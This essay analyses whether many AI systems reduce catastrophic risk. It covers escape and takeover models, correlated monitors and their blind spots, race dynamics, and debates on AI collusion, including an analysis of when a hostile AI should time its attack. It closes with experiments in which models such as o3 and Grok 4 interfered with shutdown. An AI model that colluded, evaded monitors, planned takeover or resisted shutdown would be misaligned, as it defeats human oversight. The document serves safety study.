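Suppose there are four systems, with capabilities 10, 6, 5 and 4, and the strongest tries to escape. If only its strongest rival can oppose it, the contest is 10 against 6 and it escapes. If the other three cooperate perfectly, their capabilities add up to 15 and they stop it. The blogger considers it more realistic to assume imperfect cooperation, where the capability of a group of *M* systems is the sum of its members' capabilities divided by *M*ᶜ, and the systems form whichever group is most effective.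 The exponent *c* measures how much effectiveness is lost in collaboration. At *c* = 0 cooperation is perfect, and at *c* = 1 or above a group is never stronger than its best member.

The last refinement multiplies the strength the others can bring together by a factor *a*. A value below 1 means that escaping is easier than catching, for instance because a hostile system can hide its intentions until the best moment.

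| Assumption | What the others muster against the system with capability 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest rival only | 6 | Escapes |
| Perfect cooperation | 15 | Stopped |
| Costly cooperation (*c* = 0.5) | 8.7 | Escapes |
| Costly cooperation, advantage to the escaper (*c* = 0.5, *a* = 0.5) | 4.3 | Escapes |

In the last case, the system with capability 6 could escape too, because the other three, including the strongest, would count for only 5.5 against it. When escaping is no easier than catching, only the most capable system can escape, so people would know which one to watch. They can't be sure of this when the escaper has an advantage, because a less capable system might also escape.

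The effect of adding systems depends heavily on these assumptions. If only the strongest rival counts, the chance of catastrophe is the chance that the most capable system is hostile. If each system has a 5% chance of being hostile, the chance of catastrophe is 5% whether there are two systems or 200, even though the chance that at least one is hostile grows with the number of systems.

The result is very different under perfect cooperation. If capabilities are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the chance that the strongest of *n* systems outweighs all the others together is 1/(*n* − 1)!. This is 1 in 2 for three systems, 1 in 24 for five, and about 1 in 3.6 million for 11. Catastrophe also requires the strongest system to be hostile. If the probability of that is 5%, the chance of catastrophe with 11 systems is about 1 in 70 million.

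This result depends on capabilities being fairly even. The blogger suspects that each improvement will multiply a system's capability. The distribution of capabilities would then have a long upper tail, and the gap between the best systems and the typical one would widen over time. Under the blogger's assumptions, a system one standard deviation above the median is about 2.7 times as capable as the median early on and about 24 times as capable later. A crowd of ordinary systems may then be unable to counter it.

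Since nobody knows the right values, the blogger assigned a probability distribution to each. The chance that a system is hostile averages 5% but could be much higher, and *c* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The median value of *a* is about 0.37, so in a typical case the escaper has to overcome only a little more than a third of the opposition its rivals could otherwise mount.

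When capabilities were still fairly similar, the chance of catastrophe was, with 95% confidence, at most 0.15 with 10 systems and at most 0.01 with 200. When capabilities varied widely, chances above 0.10 remained quite likely even with 200 systems.

Using ten systems instead of one does not improve the pessimistic end of the estimate, although it may lower the average. Under the blogger's distribution, the hostility of a single unguarded system already has a 95% upper bound of about 0.146. Using 200 systems gives a clear improvement, but only while their capabilities are similar.

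The model also treats hostility as equally likely at every level of capability. A LessWrong commenter on *Redundant AI alignment* gave a reason to expect hostility to become more likely as capability increases. People can supervise a weak system effectively, but a stronger one searches through more possible actions, including more ways of manipulating its supervisor. The blogger replied that the model is meant for systems too advanced for people to supervise well, but agreed that it might be best to assume a rising probability to see the worst case.

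Adding systems can increase the risk if more capable systems are more likely to be hostile. Suppose capability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a system's chance of being hostile is a tenth of its capability, which averages 5% as before. If only the strongest rival can oppose a hostile system, the chance of catastrophe is 5% with one system and about 9% with 11, because the strongest of 11 is usually more capable than a single system drawn at random, and therefore more likely to be hostile.

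The blogger concludes that redundancy probably helps at first and then helps less, perhaps quickly. But the model leaves out two things that would make redundancy less useful from the start. A hostile system might hide its plans and join forces with others, as the blogger acknowledges. Systems might also turn hostile for the same reason, whereas the model assumes that every other system is willing to help catch the escaper. If a shared cause makes all 11 systems hostile 2.5% of the time, that risk remains even when perfect cooperation would reduce the model's figure to 1 in 70 million.

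### Why similar watchers stop helping

Correlation also limits how much people gain by having several AI systems judge the same thing. Suppose *N* systems each estimate how dangerous a proposed action is, and people average the estimates. Each estimate has variance σ², which measures how widely it scatters around the truth. Each pair of estimates has correlation *r*, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if the errors are identical.

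The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by *N*². There are *N* variances of σ² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *r*σ², so the total comes to

σ²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*).

The second term shrinks towards zero as *N* grows, while the first doesn't change. Suppose a single watcher's estimate has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 10 points. Averaging the estimates of several watchers reduces it as follows:

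| Watchers | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 7.1 |

If the errors of every pair of watchers have correlation *r*, no number of watchers can do better than 1/*r* independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, a million watchers do about as well as two independent ones. A developer who already has ten such watchers would gain more by replacing one with an independently built system than by adding ninety more of the same kind. Researchers would have to measure how strongly the errors of today's models correlate.

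Averaging watchers' judgments is a poor way to catch rare hostile acts, since one watcher that notices something may be outnumbered by nine that don't. People could instead investigate whenever any watcher raises an alarm. Suppose each watcher misses a hostile act 20% of the time. Three independent watchers would all miss it 0.8% of the time. If a shared blind spot made all three catch or miss the act together in half of cases, and they were independent in the rest, they would all miss it 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.8%, or about 10% of the time. A hundred such watchers would still all miss it 10% of the time.

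Nagaraj and Lee derive a similar floor for detection, which extra monitoring cannot lower. Dung and Mai (2025) make the same point in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* about "defence in depth", which means layering several safety techniques so that one can fail without disaster. How well this works depends on how uncorrelated the layers' failures are.

### How the number of developers affects care

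In the models so far, the chance that a system is hostile is fixed. But independently built systems usually come from competing developers, and competition may affect how carefully they work. Making a population more diverse could therefore also make each system in it more dangerous.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of a race among several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When μ is high, capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners on safety.

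A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all the teams choose the same level of safety, *s*. Suppose one team lowers its level by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by *se*, so it gains ε*se*/μ. However, it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous, so it loses ε/*n* on average. The teams settle where the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if μ/(*en*) is above 1.

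Teams therefore take less care when there are more of them. Each team is less likely to win without cutting corners, so it gives less weight to the danger that cutting corners would add to such a win, while the advantage from cutting corners is as large as before. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five each choose 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%.

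Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster at a moderate enmity of 0.5:

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
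| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams reduce the danger only when each team knows just its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, weak teams take risks, but a weak team is less likely to win when five are racing. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes more risks if the runner-up is close behind, and a larger field makes a close runner-up more likely.

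*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often, which supports the idea that weaker teams take more risks. In the 2013 model, a trailing team's risk-taking is harmless unless that team wins, because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) drops that assumption and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about numbers. In its model, every competitor develops a working technology, and the least restrained one determines the chance of catastrophe. Looser restrictions also strengthen a competitor in the contest for a prize. A single developer would be relatively careful, two competitors would be the worst case, and adding more would reduce recklessness.

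This is because a small increase in strength is less likely to decide the winner when there are more competitors. In Polborn's model, the benefit of such an increase is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 0.25 for two competitors, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. The loss from a catastrophe falls much more slowly as the number of competitors grows, since even a competitor with little chance of winning wants to survive.

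Polborn notes that the result requires the prize to be fairly small. His equilibrium condition implies that three competitors are safer than two only if the most reckless of them values winning less than it fears the catastrophe. The most reckless competitor also determines how careful everyone is, because the others gain nothing by being more careful than it is. Polborn's comparison holds that competitor's preferences fixed, but a new entrant could be more reckless than anyone already in the race, which could outweigh the benefit of having more competitors.

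Polborn's later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool among more firms shifts more of it to speed and raises the chance of doom if one of them succeeds. In the 2025 model, by contrast, restraint uses no resources and only makes a competitor weaker.

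They also find that above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving their goal to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. The number of firms may have a natural limit. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that only the most competitive teams will enter a winner-takes-all race that requires heavy investment.

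*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed numbers. In its model, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Going faster raises the danger for everyone, because less safety research has been done by the time the AI becomes powerful. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five, by which point the labs are using as much computing power on capability as the model allows.

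Gan took the 75% for three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to it, so these percentages are not forecasts, and the informative part is how the risk changes with the number of labs. A lab in this model accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 5.0 percentage points when there are two labs, 8.3 when there are three, and 10.6 when there are four. The threshold rises because each lab counts only its own share of the hazard it creates, which is smaller when there are more labs, and because each lab has more rivals from whom it could take the prize.

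The first reason depends on the assumption that, at a given speed, adding a lab doesn't change the industry's total danger, so each lab contributes less. Gan also tried assuming that every lab adds a fixed amount of danger. Labs may then slow down as their number grows, because the prize is worth less to each when more labs share it. The total risk still rose in every case he calculated, because more labs were adding danger.

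Coordination has a larger effect than number in Gan's model. The chance of catastrophe is 53% when two labs race and 75% when three do, but 6% when three labs follow a common rule on speed. Without a rule, halving how much the prize depends on who arrives first lowers the three-lab figure to 49%. Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings at once, because nobody could then get ahead. But publishing would probably make their systems more alike, which would raise the chance that they share a flaw.

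The risk also depends on what rivals know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams were safest when they knew nothing about anyone's capability. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how quickly firms learn that a rival has stopped. If each of two firms can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race always ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and stop too. They add that the argument extends to more than two firms. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, racing until disaster strikes can become self-enforcing. A race among many developers therefore need not be reckless if they can quickly see and respond to each other's restraint.

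Competition between developers could make them careless enough to cancel the benefit of diversity. If all 11 systems shared a single design that is hostile 5% of the time, the chance of a hostile majority would be 5%. If the systems were independent, each would need about a 27% chance of being hostile to make a hostile majority as likely. But if half the time a shared cause determined whether all of them or none were hostile, each system's chance of being hostile would only have to rise from 5% to 10%.

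## Arguments over whether AI systems would restrain one another

A model of many AI systems has to assume something about whether the others would act against a hostile one, and people have disagreed about this for decades. One idea is that people could get trustworthy answers from several untrustworthy AI systems, as long as the systems checked one another and could not cooperate. The engineer Eric Drexler recalls in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish this idea around 1990. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the opposite view. In *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015), Paul Christiano quotes his advice that anyone who can't reach a goal safely with one AI shouldn't imagine doing it safely with two or more.

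Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, distinguishes two kinds of world with many AIs. In an "AI-oligopoly", a few distinct systems compete in a roughly stable balance. A "fully diluted" world has an almost unlimited number of systems. Yudkowsky usually pictures something like an oligopoly, with perhaps twenty very capable systems. The hope that a society of AI systems would police itself fits a fully diluted world better.

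### Spreading power

A single dominant AI could redistribute the world's resources however it liked, so, as Millidge points out, the outcome would depend entirely on how well its makers had aligned it when they created it. If many systems held similar power, the failure of one would do limited damage. Engineers store copies of important data in several buildings for the same reason, and constitutions divide power so that one bad official can't take over. But spare hardware costs money, and divided governments are slow. Concentrating power is often more efficient, so power is unlikely to stay divided unless somebody works to keep it that way.

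Dividing power also protects people from a tyrant who owns a dominant AI. Alignment doesn't remove this danger, because an AI aligned with its owner would obey the tyrant, with terrible results for everyone else.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised technology, accepts that a world with many powerful actors has its own dangers, including the chance that any small group could kill everyone. But it objects that people treat the unipolar alternative as safe, when at the extreme that alternative means one authority controlling a superintelligence and keeping order by strict surveillance. The post prefers a network of specialised AI services to a single general agent.

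People might also gain bargaining power if AI systems competed for their support. A commenter on John Wentworth's *Godzilla Strategies* (2022) notes that customers do better when they can choose between companies, and small states do better when several great powers want them as allies. The commenter adds that the alternative to two different AI systems would probably be two copies of the same one, since the same computing power could run either pair. People could help whichever system treated them better only if the two were different.

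Wentworth replies that people would matter about as much as a fly in a fight between giant monsters. Both views could be right at different times. People's support is worth competing for as long as AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and legal permission to operate, but it loses its value once the systems can get these things for themselves.

### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the best-known version of the optimistic case in an interview with TIME in early 2024. He said that if someone built a badly behaved AI, by mistake or on purpose, smarter, good ones would take it down, and he compared them to a society's police and armies. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if powerful AI were freely available. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns almost anywhere.

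American gun ownership shows that order can survive when weapons are widespread, but a person with a rifle can't threaten the whole country. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) compares advanced AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon, because its owner could have it improve itself or design something far more destructive. Widely available AI would have to be strong enough to counterbalance the leading systems but too weak to cause a catastrophe, which the essay argues would be difficult to achieve. The essay objects to distributing systems that could improve themselves or design something so destructive, but it accepts that spreading weaker AI widely in the near term might well improve the odds of a good outcome.

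*Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* argues that LeCun's plan can work only if developers can make the defensive AI reliably good and it keeps a large advantage over any bad one. Outnumbering bad AIs may not provide that advantage. If one attacker can release a virus in a week and a vaccine takes a year, nine defenders working on the vaccine will be too late. They would do much better against an attacker who needed a year of preparation that they could detect.

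LeCun doesn't expect defensive AI systems to be needed often. He told TIME that the urge to dominate comes from our evolution as a social species, that orangutans lack it because they live mostly alone, and that nobody would build it into a machine. His argument addresses the fear of an AI that wants power for its own sake, but not Omohundro's example of a chess robot that resists being unplugged only because it can't play chess when it is off.

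LeCun called for a wide variety of AI assistants in a 2026 speech to a United Nations conference, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026). He argued that a society needs them for the same reason it needs a varied press. His proposal, Project Tapestry, would have institutions around the world jointly train one model, which anyone could then adapt. The resulting assistants would have many languages and political outlooks, but they might share the underlying model's flaws and all fail to notice the same attack.

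### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

Policing fails if the police join the criminals. Drexler thinks people can arrange for this not to happen, and lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| There are few systems | There are many |
| A plot can succeed without everyone | One defector is enough to ruin it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | Their histories differ and their goals conflict |
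| Any system can communicate with any other | Information flows only through a few channels |
| They deal with each other repeatedly and see what the others did | Each makes a single decision and sees little |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They know little about their situation |

Suppose an AI system designs a water plant and hides a flaw in it. Two other systems, trained differently, review the design, and each benefits from reporting flaws. The designer needs both to keep quiet but can't contact them. Adding more reviewers makes the flaw harder to keep secret. If 20 reviewers each had an independent 10% chance of exposing it, it would stay secret only about 12% of the time.

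Drexler claims that some arrangements of this kind can work, which is enough to refute the view that very capable AI systems will inevitably collude. He does not claim that releasing more kinds of AI makes the world safer. Agents on the open internet can message each other and interact repeatedly, and many of them have learned from much the same text. When readers raised such points, Drexler answered that one failed arrangement doesn't show that all arrangements fail. His logic is sound, but it gives little reassurance about a population of AI systems that nobody has arranged.

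Having more systems can also help the plotters. Authoritarian rulers often keep their inner circles small, because a large circle makes it easier for a rebel to find enough allies for a coup. If a plot needs every system to stay silent, each added system makes it riskier for the plotters. But if any five systems are enough to carry it out, there are only six possible groups of plotters among six systems, and 15,504 among twenty. Adding systems therefore reduces the risk of a plot succeeding when Drexler's second condition holds, and may increase it otherwise.

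### Yudkowsky's reply

When Drexler published the argument online in 2022, Yudkowsky responded with a hypothetical case of 20 systems, all much smarter than people. Each system would do better if they all cooperated than if they all betrayed one another. Yudkowsky thought it hubris to expect people to trick such systems into betrayal. In his view, each system could model how the others were likely to think and cooperate with those it expected to cooperate in return, while people couldn't model the systems well enough to take part in this cooperation.

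The deal's appeal depends on what people can offer a system that defects. Suppose a plot is sure to succeed and worth 100 in total, the plotters share it equally, and people offer 10 to a system that exposes it. Two plotters would each get 50, so both stay in. With 20 plotters, each share falls to 5, and exposing the plot is worth more. But if the prize is control of the whole future, worth a million on the same scale, each of the 20 would get 50,000, more than any reward people could offer. Yudkowsky has the larger prize in mind, while Drexler wants to keep any plot so unlikely to succeed that even a large prize isn't worth pursuing.

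Another participant in the discussion argued that AI systems with different long-term goals would be enemies anyway, because only one of them could shape the universe as it wished. Yudkowsky agreed with the reply that enemies can still have a common interest. Two systems that each want the whole universe would both rather toss a coin for it than be turned off by people. They would be indifferent only if one's gain was always exactly the other's loss, and he doubted that developers could set goals that precisely.

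An AI system might side with people against another AI system. To either system, people are one more party with different goals, and an alliance with them could be just as useful as an alliance with the other system. Yudkowsky's prediction that AI systems would side with each other against people therefore depends on AI systems being able to trust each other in a way that they and people can't.

Drexler considered Yudkowsky's argument irrelevant to his proposal and said that dismissing a promising approach would require something like a theorem. Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof to exist. He accepted that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asked how people could use them to stop stronger systems from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that such systems could still excel at limited tasks, such as engineering design and planning against simulated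 attacks. He said people could use them to build strong defences first, with far greater resources than any later attacker would have.

Yudkowsky would still rather have one AI that thinks only about a single engineering problem. Systems meant to detect each other's lies must think about minds and deception, which he considers among the most dangerous subjects for an AI to be good at. By this point the argument had shifted from whether all AI systems would collude to whether systems weak enough not to collude could do anything useful in time.

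### Whether training produces colluders

Christiano's essay, which Drexler cites with approval, uses an example to explain how hard it is to rule out collusion. Two agents each get a chance to steal a cookie every day. A successful theft is worth 1 to the thief. If the other agent interferes, the thief loses 2 and the other agent gains 1. Since each agent profits from catching the other, it seems that neither will steal.

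But the agents meet every day. If both steal and look the other way, each gains 1 a day. An agent that breaks this arrangement gets 2 today (1 from its own theft and 1 from interfering), but nothing afterwards if the other agent retaliates by always interfering. Looking the other way is therefore at least as good whenever an agent values each day at least half as much as the day before. Meeting only once removes this incentive, but the agents might still collude by making binding promises or predicting each other's choices. Christiano keeps closing such loopholes but is not sure he has found them all.

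He is still not very worried, because whether agents look for such loopholes depends on how developers train them. The usual method makes many small adjustments, each improving the system's score on the situations it has just faced. In simple cases, mathematicians can prove that the system will, over a long run, do almost as well as any fixed alternative would have done in those same situations. An agent that ignores thefts does worse than one that interferes on the same days, so training pushes it towards interfering. The goodwill it earns by ignoring thefts doesn't count, because the comparison holds the other agent's behaviour fixed.

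The proof assumes a simpler mathematical landscape than that of a large neural network. Christiano also assumes that training rewards individual actions, and that long-term aims affect it only through human judgments of those actions. Developers have since partly moved away from this approach. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* (2026) describes how they now train agents to coordinate on coding projects too large for a single agent. The essay argues that this teaches a general readiness to cooperate, and that good and bad occasions for cooperation look so alike that it would be hard to teach agents to cooperate only on the good ones.

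A commenter on the essay disagrees, defining collusion as a secret agreement and arguing that developers could train agents not to make such agreements. This would prevent hidden plots, but agents can also cooperate openly against people's wishes, as OpenAI's agents mostly did in the Hugging Face attack. Commercial demand for good teamwork is a more serious problem for Drexler's argument than the cookie example. He expects developers to find opposed roles practical, and they often are for checking work, but developers also want agents that work well together.

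### Why safeguards that work for hardware might fail

Wentworth objects to using one AI to control another, even if the AIs don't collude. He compares it to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. Researchers can list ways the plan might fail and find a remedy for each, but he would still expect Tokyo to end up in ruins, because something nobody thought of will go wrong and the plan has no margin for error.

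Several readers pointed out that engineers often build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Data centres keep three copies of a file so they can recover it when one disk fails, and computer memory corrects its own small errors. Wentworth replied that a well-tested mathematical theory explains why error correction works, and that no such theory exists for AI alignment. Disks also fail mostly at random and independently of one another, while a hostile AI might choose to act when the other safeguards were weakest.

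Wentworth narrowed his claim in the discussion. He objects to relying mainly on one AI to save people from another, but thinks a second AI could be a workable addition to a plan that already solved the hard parts of alignment some other way. This is close to what Drexler says about combining methods, but they disagree about whether the second AI would add much.

### A thousand strange aims

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that having many different AI systems does not help if none of them is any good. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a thousand AI systems that care about slightly different strange things. People would have no lasting place in such a world, they say, unless some of the systems specifically wanted them to flourish.

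Yudkowsky and Soares concede that if developers knew how to make one AI in ten good, people might build a great many and hope that the good ones could negotiate a tenth of the universe for them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assumed the same one in ten when they tentatively judged a world of many superintelligences safer. Both pairs therefore think a good minority could protect people, but they disagree about whether there would be one. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers are nowhere near a 10% success rate. A thousand independent attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one good system if the success rate were one in a thousand, but only a 0.1% chance if it were one in a million.

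The argument treats caring about people as something a system either gets exactly right or fails at entirely. Some participants in the Drexler discussion thought partial success more likely. For example, two AIs might both want to keep people alive, but one might want to remove pleasure from their lives and the other to give them extreme amounts of it. The obvious compromise is to keep people alive and leave their pleasures alone. As with averaging estimates, compromise helps only if the systems err in different directions.

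The thousand-AI argument also concerns the long run. A system that cares nothing for people might still report a rival now because it gains from doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a period in which many AI systems behave well enough, but they expect it to end. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they describe an ordinary Tuesday on which the world crosses a threshold, after which the systems could push people aside if they coordinated.

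Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the first very capable AI would have equals. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* (Sable is the AI in their book), they note that a nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.98 new ones and explodes if each produces 1.02. After a hundred rounds, 1,000 neutrons would have become about 130 in the first case and 7,200 in the second. A small difference between two AI systems might matter as much if it means that only one of them can start developing its own technology. They call this view their best guess and say their argument doesn't depend on it.

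Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare how quickly the first power-seeking system gains power with how long it takes the second to appear. If the second arrives too late to defend itself, the world probably becomes unipolar, with no other system able to restrain the first. They regard this comparison as a starting point that needs much more precision. A world with hundreds of AI companies could still become unipolar if one of them had a long enough lead when it built the first power-seeking system.

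### Harm from the rivalry itself

In a 2016 blog post, the AI researcher Kaj Sotala worried that having more AI projects makes it more likely that at least one will fail to contain its system, even if none of them is careless. He also doubted that people could play AI systems off against each other. If the systems are much more intelligent than people, they would be more likely to manipulate people than to be manipulated by them. People could also be harmed in a conflict between AI systems. For example, a defender might defeat a hostile AI by shutting down the power grid that hospitals depend on.

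Sotala added that cautious developers might never get to deploy their systems if less cautious ones deployed theirs first. This would weaken LeCun's plan, which requires the good AI to be ready when the bad one appears. The race models give some support to this worry, though their results differ on whether more competitors always make the problem worse.

Competition can also hurt people even when no AI system is hostile. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* (2024) gives the example of companies that treat their workers a little better than they have to, which they can afford because customers don't compare prices carefully. If AI tools made every customer an expert at finding the lowest price, these companies might have to cut those benefits to survive, and workers could lose a lot for a small saving to customers. Competition might also push companies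 to use AI to find pesticides whose harms are hard to trace.

AI Impacts also gives counterarguments to its own case. Its contributors know of no example in which this sort of competition threatened humanity's existence, and they say AI might make such problems easier to solve. These harms would also not be hostile outcomes, and an AI that looks for hostile rivals would do nothing to prevent them.

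War is a more direct route to catastrophe. Torges (2021) argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that AI systems could fail to reach a bargain, with disastrous results, even if developers had aligned each one. For example, two countries with perfectly loyal AI advisers could still go to war if each adviser overestimated its own side's chances, as in Goldstein's bargaining model.

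### Would rivals attack too early?

Rivalry might also force hostile AI systems to act before they are ready. An AI that plans to take over grows stronger by waiting, but new rivals appear while it waits. Suppose it must first defeat humanity and then fight the other AI systems, and that all the systems, including itself, are equally likely to win that fight. Its chance of taking control is then its chance of defeating humanity divided by the total number of systems.

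The table starts with a single system that has a 1% chance of defeating humanity. In one case this chance doubles every year, up to 100%, while the number of systems grows by half. In the other case the two growth rates are swapped.

| Years of waiting | The AI's power grows faster than the number of systems | The number of systems grows faster than the AI's power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
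| 2 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 0.06% |

In the first case, the AI does best by waiting about seven years and attacking when it is almost sure to defeat humanity. In the second, it should attack at once, even though it will almost certainly fail. A world of fast-multiplying, slowly improving AI systems would then produce a stream of weak attacks, giving people plenty of warning. New versions of a product also count as rivals, so an AI that expected its developer to replace it with a version that had different motives would have a particular reason to attack soon.

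The second case is reassuring only if the attacks are weak and there are few of them. If a hundred systems each attacked with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%. People would also have to interpret the warnings correctly. For example, one AI might provoke a rival into a damaging but unsuccessful attack, hoping that frightened governments would stop anyone from building more competitors.

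The model also assumes that an AI wants everything or nothing. Two systems with different goals could agree to divide the world in proportion to their strength, which would remove the need to fight each other and the pressure to attack early. An AI that was reasonably satisfied with its permitted options would have little reason to risk them for a 1% chance of control. Premature attacks are therefore most likely from systems that have extreme goals and can't make reliable deals. Those that can make deals may wait together, as Yudkowsky predicts.

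A more hopeful possibility is that the other systems would oppose whichever one came closest to taking control. Each would have a selfish reason to help people stop that system, and then the next one. People could survive this way for some time even if no AI were friendly to them, but only as long as the systems did not reach a settlement that excluded people.

### Varied teams are more capable

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) recommends varied AI systems for a reason unrelated to safety. It argues that diverse teams of AI agents are more likely to make scientific breakthroughs than one superintelligent agent, because they search more widely and are slower to settle on a wrong answer. Doctors long believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, and the correct explanation, a bacterium, survived only because a few researchers kept working on it. A single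 AI model might likewise get stuck on a wrong answer that a differently built model would avoid.

The greater capability of diverse teams of AI systems doesn't by itself favour defenders or attackers. Defenders could use such teams to find weaknesses before an attacker does, and a hostile coalition could do the same. The coalition might need this ability less, because an attacker has to find only one weakness, while defenders have to find and repair all the serious ones. But defenders who start early and control the system they are protecting have time to make repairs that an attacker can't undo.

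How the AI systems in a team differ matters more for safety than for capability. Singer and Garzino Demo say that a team of copies of one model can get some of the benefits of diversity if one copy is told to reason as an economist and another as a political theorist. They add that differences in training data and design are deeper and make shared errors much less likely. A company could therefore assemble a very capable team of copies that all had the same hidden flaw.

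Singer and Garzino Demo also expect AI teams to avoid much of the friction that makes diverse human teams hard to manage. This is a problem for Drexler, who relies on differences between systems to make collusion difficult. The two claims are compatible if friction comes mainly from conflicting goals, since Singer and Garzino Demo are describing teams that ultimately serve a common purpose. In that case, differences in background alone would do little to prevent collusion, and preventing it would depend mostly on Drexler's other conditions.

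### The facts in dispute

LeCun and Drexler both favour many systems, but they need different things to be true. LeCun needs developers to build good AI and keep it ahead. Drexler can accept that no single system is trustworthy, so Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism about what AI systems will care about is a much bigger problem for LeCun. Drexler is more exposed to Yudkowsky's claim that very capable systems will find a way to cooperate. Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions of fact:

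- How often does training produce an AI that cares about people, even imperfectly? Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reason from one in ten, while Yudkowsky and Soares think the true figure is far lower.
- Can AI systems make reliable deals with each other that they couldn't make with people? Yudkowsky thinks sufficiently capable ones can. Drexler thinks people can deny them the opportunity.
- Will the most capable AI have rivals close enough to oppose it? LeCun expects gradual progress, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a threshold that one system crosses first.
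- Is it easier to attack than to defend? LeCun trusts smarter defenders to win, and Drexler wants people to prepare the defences in advance. If one system could cause a catastrophe before anyone reacted, neither plan would be enough.
- Do AI systems from different developers really differ in their flaws? Every argument for safety in variety needs them to, and a large number of companies doesn't guarantee it.

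## Experiments on single models facing shutdown

Researchers have tested how language models respond when they face shutdown while working on arithmetic problems, a situation much like that of Omohundro's chess robot. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models.

In each trial, a model works alone on a computer, solving a list of simple maths problems. It runs a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the model sees a notice that the next use of the command will shut it down. It can run the command anyway and leave the list unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on. A trial counts as resistance if the model answers later problems.

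In the first 100 runs, in 2025, OpenAI's o3 interfered with shutdown 79 times. The full study found similar behaviour in other models. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that the three most capable models in the study, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, since the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything worse than interrupt it.

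The trials in which the prompt told the model to allow shutdown are more informative. With that instruction in the user's message, GPT-5's rate of resistance fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Telling Grok 4 to accept shutdown even if it interfered with the task lowered its rate only to 67%. Its rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

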